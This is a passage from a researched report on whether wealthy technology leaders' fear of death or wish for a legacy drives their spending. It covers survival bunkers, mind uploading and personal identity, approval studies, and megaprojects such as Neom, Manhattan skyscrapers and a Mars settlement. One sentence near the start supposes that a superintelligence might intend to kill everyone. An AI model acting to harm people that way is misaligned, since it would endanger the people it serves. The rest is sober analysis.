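This effect depends on the owner's confidence in the shelter, and some owners seem to have little. *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse* (Pollen, 2024) describes a meeting between the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff and a small group of billionaires who had invested heavily in technology. They asked him whether New Zealand or Alaska was the better place for a shelter, and how they could keep their armed guards loyal after society collapsed. Rushkoff argues that such men believe they can earn enough to escape the damage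 caused by how they earn it. Their question about the guards suggests they were less sure they could escape. A bunker would also offer little protection from a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) if it intended to kill everyone.

### Whom to compare them with

UBS warns in its 2026 report that public attention goes mostly to a handful of billionaires who are hardly representative of the rest. This especially matters here, since journalists write about Thiel and Johnson partly because they say unusual things about death. There are 3,302 billionaires in the world, so a few memorable quotations can't show that technology leaders are more preoccupied with death than other rich people.

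A fair comparison would match technology leaders with people of similar age, sex and wealth who made their money in fields such as property or retail. Age and sex matter because the moonshot billionaires are 58 on average and 94% are men, while billionaires overall are 66 on average and 86% are men. Researchers could give both groups the same questionnaire about death anxiety and ask what share of their wealth they had spent on trying to live longer. They would also need to ask about other speculative investments, such as fusion and spacecraft, in case technology leaders spend more on longevity just because they like new technology.

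Most people would like more healthy years, so a survey could ask people with modest savings how much they would pay for a reasonable chance of ten more, which is what Retro hopes to provide. If many of them offered a third of their savings, Altman's investment would seem to reflect a wish that many people share, and only the amount of money would be unusual.

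## Can mind uploading satisfy the wish not to die, and who has paid for it?

Mind uploading would satisfy the wish not to die only if the resulting program were the same person and not a copy, and philosophers disagree about whether it could be. The technology is also far from ready. By late 2026, researchers could run a simplified model of a fruit fly's brain, but the simulated fly could not form memories. Technology leaders appear to have spent far less on uploading than on longevity research. Sam Altman's best-known payment towards uploading was a refundable deposit of $10,000.

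### From a dead brain to a running program

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for "whole brain emulation", the technical name for uploading. The idea was still largely theoretical then. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since and describes the steps involved.

Ideally, researchers would start while the person was alive and record the firing of individual neurons, since a map of their connections doesn't show how strongly each one responds to its inputs. After death, they would preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The slicing destroys the brain, so they couldn't repeat a bad scan. Software would trace every neuron from slice to slice and find the synapses, the junctions where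 neurons pass signals to each other, and people would correct its mistakes. Programmers would then give each simulated neuron the connections and properties of the original, and link the model to a robot or a simulated body so it could sense and act.

Someone who buys only preservation leaves no recordings of their brain activity, so researchers would have to work out from dead tissue how the living cells behaved. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that control a cell's responses. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue until a light microscope can show the synapses, and it keeps labels that identify some of those molecules. Reconstructions are also hard to check, because nobody has yet recorded every electrical pulse from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once.

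Researchers have made some of their best progress with fruit flies. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the San Francisco company Eon Systems presented in March 2026 a model of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The model made a simulated fly walk, turn and groom its antennae. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires if it crosses a threshold. The model has no rules for changing the strength of its connections, so the fly can't learn. A map of a male fly's nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, followed in September.

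A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the simulated fly. Researchers have run simulations of nearly that size on large computer clusters, but nobody has a wiring map of a whole human brain, so the simulations don't reproduce any particular person. Making such a map would also be expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, more than the combined wealth of the 440 "moonshot billionaires" counted by UBS. If the cost per neuron fell by the same proportion again, the total would be about $52 billion. However, mammals' neurons are larger and more intricate, so their reconstructions take more work to check.

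### Cryonics, implants and chatbots

Uploading differs from cryonics, although journalists often group it with other ways of keeping a mind going. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) discusses it alongside frozen brains and head transplants. Cryonics customers hope that future doctors will revive the same brain. Preservation for uploading has to save only the information in the brain, and the best fixatives lock its proteins in place, so the cells are very unlikely ever to live again. That would not suit Peter Thiel, who said he would rather keep his body. He has backed Until Labs, which raised $58 million and hopes to freeze organs and rewarm them intact.

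Brain implants attract much more money than mind uploading. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in financing for 31 companies that make implants and related devices, including $1.24 billion for Elon Musk's Neuralink. An implant reads or stimulates a living brain, but it doesn't keep any part of the person running after that brain dies. Better implants could help with the recordings that uploading needs, but most investors probably care more about treating paralysis or blindness.

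A chatbot can imitate a dead person without any information from their brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If a relative asked it about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer, while a true emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't. They call the chatbot a simulation because it reproduces the person's words but not the processes that caused them. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. A model that only learned to predict those data would also be a simulation, and wouldn't necessarily preserve anyone.

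For some people, an imitation might be enough. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) invited people to design an AI agent that would act for them after death, although the researchers don't activate the agents. One participant wanted the agent to keep improving their photographs on social media and explained, "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive." This is a wish for symbolic immortality, and granting it would take much less than an upload.

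### Who has paid

The start-up Nectome wants to preserve brains well enough for someone to upload them later. One of its founders was on a team that preserved a rabbit's brain in 2016 and won more than $26,000 from the Brain Preservation Foundation. Fortune (2018) reported that Nectome had also received nearly $1 million in US government research funding.

In March 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that 25 people, including Altman, had each paid a $10,000 deposit to join Nectome's waiting list. Altman said, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." The deposit is weak evidence of how much he wanted this, because it was refundable and small compared with the $180 million he later put into Retro Biosciences.

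The publicity hurt Nectome. Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, reported in early April that the MIT Media Lab had ended a subcontract with the company. Fortune quoted the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, who had written in 2015 that reviving or simulating a dead brain was "an abjectly false hope". He was most certain about the frozen tissue that cryonics companies store. Nectome's method preserves fine structure much better, but that doesn't address his view that simulation is beyond the promise of technology.

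Nectome also preserved a pig's brain, and later received about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2026 it began selling human preservation for $250,000, with large discounts for early buyers. As of April, it had not preserved a paying customer, and no organisation had shown that it could reliably preserve the connections throughout an entire human brain.

The Fieldcrest Foundation paid for the review by Zanichelli and colleagues, who estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The field would probably be larger if several billionaires were counting on uploading to save them, since 1 per cent of the $3 billion that Altos Labs raised for research on ageing would pay 200 scientists $150,000 each for a year. But some technologists may expect advanced AI to solve the problem, in which case they would fund AI instead of neuroscience. It would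 then be very hard to tell whether they wanted uploading or were just interested in AI.

### Would the upload be the buyer?

Suppose a dying woman is scanned perfectly, and her upload wakes in a computer remembering her childhood. The technicians then start a second copy from the same file. Both copies have her memories, and each has an equal claim to be her. But if both were the same person as the woman, they would be the same person as each other. They plainly aren't, because the technicians could switch one off while the other went on talking. Choosing one would be arbitrary, so it seems that neither is her and that she is dead. And since starting the second copy did nothing to the first, it's hard to see how the first could have been her even when it was the only one.

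Some philosophers think that a person survives through psychological continuity, meaning an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits. They can reply that the woman survives if exactly one upload continues her mental life. This rule works well in ordinary life, where minds don't divide. But it implies that if a technician in another building secretly ran the file a second time, the woman would cease to exist, even though nothing had happened to the upload that had been her a moment earlier.

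Derek Parfit accepted that the woman couldn't be identical to two people, but he denied that identity was what she should care about. He thought she should care whether someone in the future has the right psychological connections to her. One copy would give her that, so it would be strange to count the addition of a second copy as her death. By his reasoning, the prospect of two uploads was about as good as ordinary survival.

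The same argument may weaken the fear that makes a buyer want an upload. Parfit wrote that his own death seemed less bad to him once he stopped believing in a deep fact about identity, since some connections to his life would continue in other people's memories and in the effects of his advice. A buyer who fully accepted his view might not pay $250,000 for more such connections, while one who rejected it would still want to know whether she herself would wake up. If a person is a living animal, as some philosophers believe, she would not wake up, no matter how good the scan was.

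Gradual replacement doesn't clearly avoid the problem. In a story by the roboticist Hans Moravec, a machine replaces a patient's neurons one at a time while the patient stays awake. Replacing one neuron with a working substitute surely doesn't kill anyone, so if each step is harmless, the patient should survive the whole series. But harmless steps can add up to a large change, just as removing single grains from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap. And once the patient's mind is software, someone can copy it, so the duplication argument applies again. Nectome's customers are also not buying gradual replacement.

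No experiment on an upload could settle the dispute. The upload would report that the woman had survived whether or not she had, because even a mere copy would have her memories. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their review.

A legacy motive would be easier to satisfy. A founder who wants her company to follow her judgement for another century needs a reliable copy, whether or not the copy is her. The fear of death might also ease long before anyone builds an upload. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) describes an experiment by Vail and colleagues in which the prospect of extending life reduced atheists' fear of death. Nectome's co-founder similarly told MIT Technology Review that "product-market fit is people believing that it works".

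### Who approves of uploading?

If fear of death attracts people to uploading, people who fear death more should approve of it more. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants in the United States and Finland. They read a version of Moravec's story in which tiny machines replace a scientist's neurons and copy them to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then judged whether the scientist had acted morally.

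The researchers measured death anxiety in only one of the four studies, which involved 221 people at a Finnish library. Each extra point on a seven-point anxiety scale was associated with 0.15 points more approval of mind uploading, also out of seven (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.29). People with the highest possible anxiety score would therefore approve only about 0.9 points more than people with the lowest. When the researchers adjusted for sensitivity to disgust, the figure fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Interest in science fiction was about twice as strongly linked to approval, and that link appeared in all four studies.

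Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people see uploading as extending life, not as suicide, partly because participants who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading. But they also say that high scores on their suicide scale mean approval of suicide, which would reverse that result. Their clearer evidence is that participants judged a scientist who uploaded his mind about the same whether his heart stopped or kept beating.

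*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 1,007 English-speaking adults, tested a fear among AI safety researchers that uploading would appeal to callous people who might use it to gain power over others. Approval of uploading correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a tendency towards cold calculation and manipulation, and at 0.15 with psychopathy. If these traits follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.18 means that about 56% of people with above-average Machiavellianism would approve more than average, compared with 44% of everyone else. Narcissism, which went with bold decisions in studies of chief executives, had no link with approval (−0.01), so it doesn't seem to attract people to uploading.

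According to the abstract, the result for Machiavellianism came from a preregistered model, but that model was about psychopathy. Psychopathy's link with approval turned out to be weak and unstable, and the researchers later replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism in an analysis they call exploratory in the main text. The finding needs to be replicated in a new sample before anyone relies on it. Approval also correlated more strongly (0.26) with utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, such as accepting one death to save several people, and some people who gave those answers may simply want to prevent suffering.

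The 2023 article is based on more answers from the same 1,007 people. Average approval was 4.58 among those who believed that the mind ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved slightly less (a correlation of −0.19). Perhaps people who already expect to leave a mark, or to reach heaven, feel less need for a digital afterlife. If so, uploading may appeal less to a founder who is confident of her legacy than to one who fears she will leave nothing behind.

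The researchers did not ask people in any of these studies whether they wanted to be uploaded themselves, or how much danger to others they would accept in return. They also chose a story with gradual replacement and only one surviving version of the scientist, to avoid the problem of duplicates. People might approve less of a company that slices up a dead customer's brain and can run the resulting upload as often as it likes.

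### Staking a life on a theory

A person who agrees to a destructive scan is betting that the upload will work, which is an engineering question, and that a working upload would be her, which is a philosophical one. Her chance of survival is the product of the two probabilities. If the upload has a 20% chance of working, and a working upload has a 50% chance of being her, she has a 10% chance of surviving. Even perfect engineering could raise that only to 50%.

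A patient with a week to live might reasonably accept those odds. A healthy 40-year-old would risk decades of life, and she could instead wait until she was dying, when the method should have improved. Her main reason not to wait would be the risk of an accident or dementia damaging her brain first.

Early uploads could also harm someone other than the buyer. A human upload with the simulated fly's limitations would wake up unable to form new memories. It might be in constant distress, and a company could run thousands of faulty versions while looking for the error. The buyer agreed to that risk for herself, but if she dies in the scan and the upload is somebody else, her consent doesn't cover that person, who did not exist when she agreed and has to live with the result.

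Researchers cited by Laakasuo and colleagues worry that the first person to upload might gain superhuman abilities and use them to dominate others. A leader who wanted that power would have a reason to upload first, and might skip tests that a patient would insist on.

Confidence in preservation, on the other hand, should make a leader more patient. A 60-year-old who expects to die at 85 and has no other hope of survival needs uploading to work within 25 years. If he thinks preservation would give him 40% as good a chance of survival as uploading before he dies, missing that deadline would lower his estimated chance by only 60%. He therefore has less reason to endanger other people by hurrying than an equally frightened leader who thinks preservation is useless.

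## Are very large building projects attempts to outlive their builders?

Egyptian kings built tombs to live on after death, and the spells carved inside some of them leave little doubt about this motive. The motives behind modern projects are harder to establish. A desire for status probably added some floors to Manhattan's skyscrapers, but their height mostly followed the demand for space. Spectacular projects also don't reliably exceed their budgets by more than ordinary ones. Of current projects, Neom in Saudi Arabia and Elon Musk's planned settlement on Mars look most like monuments, but there is little evidence that Musk or Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who launched Neom, is trying to outlive himself.

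### Royal tombs

The oldest known pyramid inscriptions date from about 2350 BC and cover the walls of King Unas's burial chambers. They are spells to help the dead king rise, eat and join the gods. In one, the speaker assures him that he has departed alive. Unas's tomb was meant to help him literally live forever, as his religion understood it.

That belief doesn't explain the size of a tomb. Unas's pyramid was about 43 metres high, while Khufu's at Giza, built some two centuries earlier, was about 147 metres. If a king could reach the gods from a pyramid less than a third as high, Khufu must have had other reasons for building higher, such as displaying his power or outdoing his father.

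Khufu's pyramid contains no such spells. Much of his reputation as a tyrant comes from Herodotus, a Greek who wrote more than 2,000 years after Khufu's reign. Herodotus claimed that Khufu closed the temples and forced 100,000 men at a time to work for him. Archaeologists have since found the workers' bakeries and tombs, and a logbook kept by a crew that shipped limestone to the site. These finds suggest that the workers were well supplied, but they can't show how willing the workers were.

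Qin Shi Huang, who became the first emperor of China in 221 BC, sought literal immortality. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century after the emperor's death, reports that the emperor sent expeditions to find a drug to prevent death and hated any mention of dying. Sima Qian served the dynasty that replaced the emperor's, so he had a reason to make the emperor look foolish. But archaeologists have found independent support for the story of the search, in wooden strips on which local officials answered an order to look for the elixir. The popular claim that mercury pills killed the emperor does not come from Sima Qian, who says only that he fell ill on a journey.

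The emperor's tomb is weaker evidence of fear than his search for the elixir. By Sima Qian's account, work on the tomb started when he became king of Qin, at about 13, nearly three decades before the first expedition to find the elixir. Preparing a tomb was a normal task for a new king's officials, but this one grew to an unusual scale, and other people suffered for it. Sima Qian writes that 700,000 convicts laboured on the tomb and a palace, and that the next emperor had craftsmen sealed inside the tomb so they couldn't reveal its contents.

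### Why megaprojects win approval

Most modern builders, unlike an emperor ordering a tomb, need other people's money and consent. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Bent Flyvbjerg (2014) explains how they get both. He attributes the appeal of megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, to four "sublimes", or kinds of delight. The political sublime is "the rapture politicians get from building monuments to themselves and their causes". Engineers enjoy building the longest or tallest of something (the technological sublime), businesses and trade unions enjoy the money and jobs (the economic sublime), and designers and the public enjoy large, beautiful things (the aesthetic sublime).

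Of Flyvbjerg's sublimes, only the political one closely resembles a legacy motive, and even there he stresses publicity that helps politicians win the next election. He doesn't measure how much each one contributes. His account explains why it is hard to trace a megaproject to one person's fear of death, since a coalition of contractors, unions and architects may want the same bridge for their own reasons.

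About nine in ten megaprojects go over budget. The Suez Canal cost 1,900% more than planned, the Sydney Opera House 1,400% more and the Channel Tunnel 80% more. Flyvbjerg blames these overruns on optimism and deliberate misrepresentation, which he thinks lead to the "survival of the unfittest". Suppose one project would cost $2 billion and bring $3 billion in benefits, and its planners report those figures. A rival project would cost $3 billion and bring only $2.4 billion, but its promoters promise $3 billion in benefits for $1.5 billion. The second project appears to return twice its cost and the first only one and a half times, so the government builds the second, which loses money and goes 100% over budget.

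Promoters can understate a project's cost without being vain. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment", because nobody would approve anything if they knew the real cost. A promoter could reason the same way about a project that brings little prestige, such as a sewer.

### Do monuments go further over budget?

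If builders' vanity were a major cause of cost overruns, the projects most like monuments should have the largest overruns. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) compares overruns for 25 kinds of project, seven of which appear below. The figures exclude inflation.

| Kind of project | Number | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear storage | 23 | 238% | 48% |
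| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 78% |
| Information technology | 5,403 | 73% | 18% |
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 25% |
| Stadiums | 51 | 32% | 16% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 9% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 0% |

The Olympics fit the prediction, but nuclear storage has an even higher average cost overrun, and people rarely build it to be admired. Stadiums, which politicians love to open, had smaller overruns than computer systems. A standard design seems to matter more than glamour. A solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times, while a nuclear store may be the first of its kind. Flyvbjerg adds that planners who regard their project as unique fail to learn from other projects. Wanting a legacy could therefore raise costs indirectly, because someone who wants a monument will usually insist on something nobody has built before.

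The Games also have an opening date that organisers can rarely move, so when something goes wrong they have to spend more. The size of the cost overrun doesn't consistently rise with the host's ambitions. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) puts the overrun at 2% for Beijing in 2008, when China was presenting itself to the world, but 289% for Sochi in 2014 and 324% for the small American resort of Lake Placid in 1980.

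Arts buildings are a closer match for monuments, since they often carry a donor's name. Hyperallergic's *Surprise! Study Finds US Arts Orgs Overbuilt in the Last 2 Decades* describes a University of Chicago study of more than 700 American arts building projects from 1994 to 2008. Architectural Record reports that over 80% of the projects exceeded their budgets, some by as much as 200%. In the Oxford data, 71% of buildings of all kinds went over budget. The gap is modest, and the two teams collected their samples differently.

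A cost overrun measures only how far the final cost exceeded the promised one. A dictator who budgeted accurately for a useless palace would have no overrun, so these figures can't show whether monuments waste more money.

### Profit and ego in the skyline

Skyscrapers allow a better test, because economists can estimate how tall a building would be if its developer cared only about profit. Barr, Mizrach and Mundra (2014), in *Skyscraper Height and the Business Cycle*, use a simple model:

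profit = P × H − (C/2) × H² − cost of land

H is the height in floors, P is the value of each floor, and C measures how quickly construction costs rise with height. Each floor costs more to add than the one below, so profit peaks at P/C floors. If a floor is worth $10 million and C is $0.2 million, the best height is 50 floors, and the developer makes $250 million before paying for the land.

Suppose this developer would also pay $2 million per floor for the prestige of a taller building. She then builds 60 floors and makes $240 million. Her tower is 20% taller, but she gives up only 4% of her profit before land costs, because each floor close to the most profitable height adds or loses very little. Even a weak desire for prestige can therefore make buildings noticeably taller.

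In a draft paper, *Skyscraper Height*, Jason Barr (2008) tried to measure how much the wish to stand out added to the height of 458 Manhattan skyscrapers completed between 1895 and 2004. He adjusted for plot size, zoning rules, interest rates, construction costs and similar influences. He estimated that by the end of the twentieth century, this wish was adding about 15 floors to the average building, and that developers who sought a world record added about 32. He also estimated that the Empire State Building, with 102 floors, was 54 floors taller than economics alone would predict.

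These estimates are uncertain. The 15-floor estimate relies on a link between a new building's height and the average height of earlier ones, and that link was statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. The figure for record seekers is partly circular, since record-breaking buildings are exceptionally tall by definition, and some of the height attributed to ambition may be due to factors missing from the model. Barr's model also seems to underestimate how tall developers could profitably build in a boom. An economist and an architect used 1929 costs and rents to calculate that 63 floors would be most profitable on a large plot near Grand Central Station, but the model gives 41 for the same plot and year. By the 63-floor estimate, the Empire State Building would be 39 floors too tall, although it stands on a different site.

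Barr's later papers reached more qualified conclusions. *Skyscrapers and the Skyline* (Barr, 2010) found that yearly averages fitted profit maximisation, with no systematic effect of a wish to stand out. *Skyscraper Height* (Barr, 2012), the published version of the draft, compared individual buildings and found that developers did compete over height, especially during booms. Both findings can be true if most developers follow the market and a few compete over height when money is plentiful.

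The 2014 paper tested whether such races push building heights out of line with the economy. In the United States, Canada, China and Hong Kong, the height of the tallest building completed each year followed national income per person over the long run. In the United States, a 1% rise in income went with a rise of about 0.43% in height, and when height departed from this relationship, half the gap closed in about four years. If builders had been competing ever harder out of ego, heights should have drifted away from income. The test can't rule out that vanity adds a constant percentage to every building's height, because height and income would then still move together.

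Barr (2019) examined the record-breaking towers one by one and concluded that "economics needed to be present to pay for the ego". Walter Chrysler clearly wanted the world's tallest building, and John Raskob, who developed the Empire State Building, regarded Chrysler as a business rival. Nothing in Barr's account suggests that Raskob was thinking about his own death. A builder of the nearby Bank of Manhattan tower denied being in a race and told a newspaper that his building was "too high now". According to Rutgers University-Newark's *Economist Explores Why Skyscrapers Keep Getting Taller*, Barr now considers it wrong to view skyscrapers as embodiments of ego and vanity.

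Even hiring a famous architect can be a commercial decision. Spatial Economics Research Centre's *What is good architecture worth* reports that in London, buildings by famous architects were 19 floors taller than those by ordinary architects on similar sites. London's planners decide case by case, and hiring a famous architect seems to help developers get permission for more floors to rent. In Chicago, where fixed rules leave less room for persuasion, about 3% of skyscrapers are by famous architects, compared with 25% in London.

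Political leaders who answer to fewer people seem to build more extravagantly. The political scientists Haakon Gjerløw and Carl Henrik Knutsen studied 4,704 skyscrapers completed since 1900 and describe the results in Good Authority. Autocracies built more of them than democracies, even after adjustments for income, oil wealth and population, and the same country built more when it became less democratic. Autocracies also put more unused height above the top occupied floor. At the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, 244 of the 828 metres are above that floor. But autocrats might build to impress foreign investors or domestic rivals, so the study doesn't show that they build because they fear death. Company leaders with more discretion should similarly have more room to indulge expensive personal tastes, whatever the motives behind them.

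### Neom

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia was 32 when he announced Neom, a new region in the desert. The National's *Crown prince Mohammed details astonishing plans for $500bn NEOM mega-city* put the cost at $500 billion. Neom's centrepiece, The Line, was to be a pair of mirrored skyscrapers 170 kilometres long. Dezeen's *The Line will "keep proving" critics wrong says Saudi crown prince* reports that he claimed the design as his own. According to Arab News (2023), the kingdom aims to create a new civilisation for the future.

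The best-known evidence of a legacy motive is second-hand. Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's MBS allegedly invokes the pharaohs* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that planners at a Neom board meeting offered simpler designs for a zero-carbon city. The crown prince reportedly replied, "I want to build my pyramids." He may have had in mind how long pyramids last, or how many tourists they attract. If the report is accurate, his choice is better evidence of his motives than his remark, because a leader who wanted only a clean city could have accepted a simpler design.

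By 2026 the project had shrunk drastically. Semafor's *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* reports that Neom had expected 1.5 million residents by 2030 and now expects at most 100,000. Domus' *The Line?* (2026) notes that the report of the halt relied on anonymous sources and that neither Neom nor the government had confirmed it. According to L'Orient Today, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, who runs the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, told reporters that Neom had postponed some projects but cancelled none, and that finishing The Line by 2030 would be "good to have" but "not a must have". The law firm Steptoe, however, writes that construction of The Line has all but ceased and that the fund cancelled contracts worth billions of dollars for Trojena, Neom's mountain resort.

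Saudi citizens bear much of the loss, since the Public Investment Fund (PIF) invests the state's money. Semafor's *Saudi’s PIF takes $8 billion writedown on megaprojects* (2025) reports that the fund cut the value of its five largest developments, including Neom, by $8 billion in its 2024 accounts. Flyvbjerg notes that Airbus's chief executive lost his job because of delays to the A380. Neom also has a new chief executive, but nobody can dismiss the crown prince over delays. Rising costs and lower oil prices still forced him to scale back, although he has far more discretion than any company founder.

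### A clock and a private city

Jeff Bezos is paying for a mechanical clock meant to run for 10,000 years inside a mountain on his land in Texas. He describes it as a symbol of long-term thinking, and installation began in 2018. The inventor Danny Hillis proposed the clock decades ago, and Bezos's role is mainly to fund it. His reported contribution of $42 million would be 0.02% of a $200 billion fortune, so it is weak evidence of how much he cares about leaving something that lasts. The project also shows that a monument can be built to outlast its builder by centuries without endangering others, since if the clock fails, Bezos loses his money but hardly anyone else is worse off.

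California Forever, a company that wants to build a city north-east of San Francisco, has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on more than 60,000 acres of farmland. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Reid Hoffman. The company argues, correctly, that California badly needs homes and jobs, and land can become far more valuable once it gains permission for housing. With so many backers, no one person would get the credit for the city. The project also needs local consent, and in 2024, after strong opposition, the company withdrew a ballot measure that would have allowed construction. It then tried to get a neighbouring town to annex the land. Investors will bear most of the loss if the plan fails, but local residents would have to live with the traffic and the demand for water if it succeeds.

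### The settlement on Mars

Musk's plan for Mars is explicitly linked to the death of humanity rather than his own. His rocket company, SpaceX, wrote in its May 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." Fortune (2026) reports that money from the sale would help finance projects to put people on the Moon and Mars.

SpaceX has tied some of Musk's pay to a settlement on Mars. In January 2026, the board granted him a billion restricted shares in 15 equal parts. According to Fortune (2026), they vest only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. The award could then be worth $600 billion or more.

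That gives Musk a financial reason to pursue Mars, but a smaller one than it seems. He already held about 5 billion shares, worth roughly $700 billion at the expected valuation of $1.75 trillion. If SpaceX reached $7.5 trillion without issuing many new shares, they would be worth

$700 billion × 7.5 / 1.75 = $3 trillion

even if nobody lived on Mars. The colony would increase his holding by only a fifth. He also talked about Mars before he founded SpaceX in 2002, so the award can't be what first interested him. And it was hardly a condition that outsiders forced on him, because he controlled 85.1% of the votes before the share sale, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026).

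Musk is 55, and a city of a million people on another planet could easily take longer to build than he has left to live. Someone who works for a result he may never see is probably not doing it mainly for comfort in old age. His motive is otherwise hard to identify, because he could be building the colony to help humanity survive or to win glory. If a rival company got there first, someone who wanted humanity to survive would be relieved, while someone who wanted glory would be disappointed.

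If the project failed, shareholders would lose money, including anyone who bought shares in the public sale. The settlers, who would presumably volunteer, would face the physical danger, as would any children born on Mars, who would have had no choice. People on Earth might also face more danger if leaders who regarded Mars as a backup became less careful at home. A colony that still needed spare parts and medicine from Earth would be a poor backup because it could not survive long without them.

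### AI data centres

Giant data centres resemble monuments in their cost and their owners' rivalry over size, but ordinary commercial demand can explain them. AI companies need computing power to train models and serve customers, and they can rent out what they don't use. Semafor reports that as work stopped on The Line, a planned 170-kilometre building at Neom, Saudi Arabia was investing in utilities and data connections there to attract AI companies that would build data centres. Officials trying to make Neom less costly apparently saw data centres as a better prospect than The Line.

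A data centre would also be an odd way to be remembered. Its chips become outdated within years, few people go inside, and it looks like a warehouse from the road. An AI developer who wanted a lasting name would more likely seek it through what the machines produced.

Researchers could look for vanity in data centres much as Barr did in Manhattan, by estimating the most profitable size and checking whether owners exceed it. They would have to allow for the fact that some kinds of training work better with many chips close together at one huge site than spread across several small ones. A company might also build more than its customers need today because it expects demand to grow or fears that a rival will get ahead. A wish for a monument would be a better explanation if an owner paid extra to hold the record for size when it could have bought the same computing power for less elsewhere.

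### The monuments nobody sees

Surviving monuments are a biased sample of those that people attempted. In the 1930s, Soviet builders started work in Moscow on a Palace of the Soviets that would have been the tallest building in the world. War interrupted them, and the city later turned the foundations into an open-air swimming pool. The Sydney Opera House was completed, but Flyvbjerg argues that the dispute over its costs destroyed the career of its architect, Jørn Utzon, and he counts the buildings Utzon never got to design among the project's losses.

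The same bias has misled scholars. In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners benefit from underestimating difficulties, because they also underestimate their ability to solve them. He based this on 11 projects and admitted to a colleague that he had deliberately emphasised unexpected successes. An earlier study that inspired him covered 10 to 15 projects, including the Panama Canal, and left out failures. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, tested the idea on 2,062 public projects from 104 countries. In about 80% of them, unexpected benefits did not make up for the extra cost.

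Flyvbjerg and Bester's data omit projects that governments rejected, which can make planners look more biased than they are. Suppose planners make honest mistakes, overestimating costs half the time and underestimating them the other half. If governments approve only the projects that look cheap, they will mostly choose those with underestimated costs, and the approved projects will go over budget on average even though nobody lied. But badly run projects often keep their accounts secret, so Flyvbjerg and Bester think the true overruns are probably larger than the ones they found.

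The buildings that survive also make ancient rulers seem more preoccupied with death than they were. Egyptians built tombs of stone at the edge of the desert, where they lasted, but built houses and even palaces of mud brick, mostly on land that the Nile flooded or farmers later ploughed. Visitors today therefore see mainly what kings spent on the afterlife.

A leader who hopes to be remembered for a great work may similarly misjudge the odds. Khufu is an encouraging example because his pyramid still stands. King Sekhemkhet began a pyramid about a century before him, but the builders abandoned it when it was a few metres high, and sand covered it until the 1950s.

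## Do well-documented technological disasters show these motives at work?

Stockton Rush, who died with four other people when his Titan submersible imploded in 2023, had said he wanted to be remembered as an innovator. But official investigators blamed poor engineering, money problems and overconfidence, none of which requires a desire for legacy. Similarly, a wish for greatness helps to explain why the failed French canal project at Panama began, but not why its leader chose a dangerous plan. The link between motive and risk is clearer in the case of a fatal blood transfusion in Moscow, but the man who died was the one who had chosen to take the risk.

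### Testing a motive within one case

Process tracing tests explanations of a single event against detailed evidence of how it happened. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. If a leader had shown no interest in being remembered before a disaster, for example, a legacy motive would explain it poorly. Other evidence can come close to proving an explanation, such as a private note in which the leader rejects a safer design because nobody would remember it. Historians rarely find such notes, so they usually rely on weaker clues.

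It helps to ask whether anyone recorded the motive before the disaster, whether anyone warned the leader, what reason the leader gave for overriding the warnings, and whether another motive explains the choice equally well. The date of the evidence matters because people start looking for signs of vanity once they know a project has failed.

### De Lesseps at Panama

Ferdinand de Lesseps, a former French diplomat, became a national hero when his Suez Canal opened in 1869. He was born in November 1805, according to Grace's Guide, so he was 73 when a congress met in Paris in May 1879 to consider a canal across Central America. De Lesseps insisted on digging it at sea level, without locks, as he had at Suez. Linda Hall Library's *Panama Canal* concludes that this plan doomed the entire French effort.

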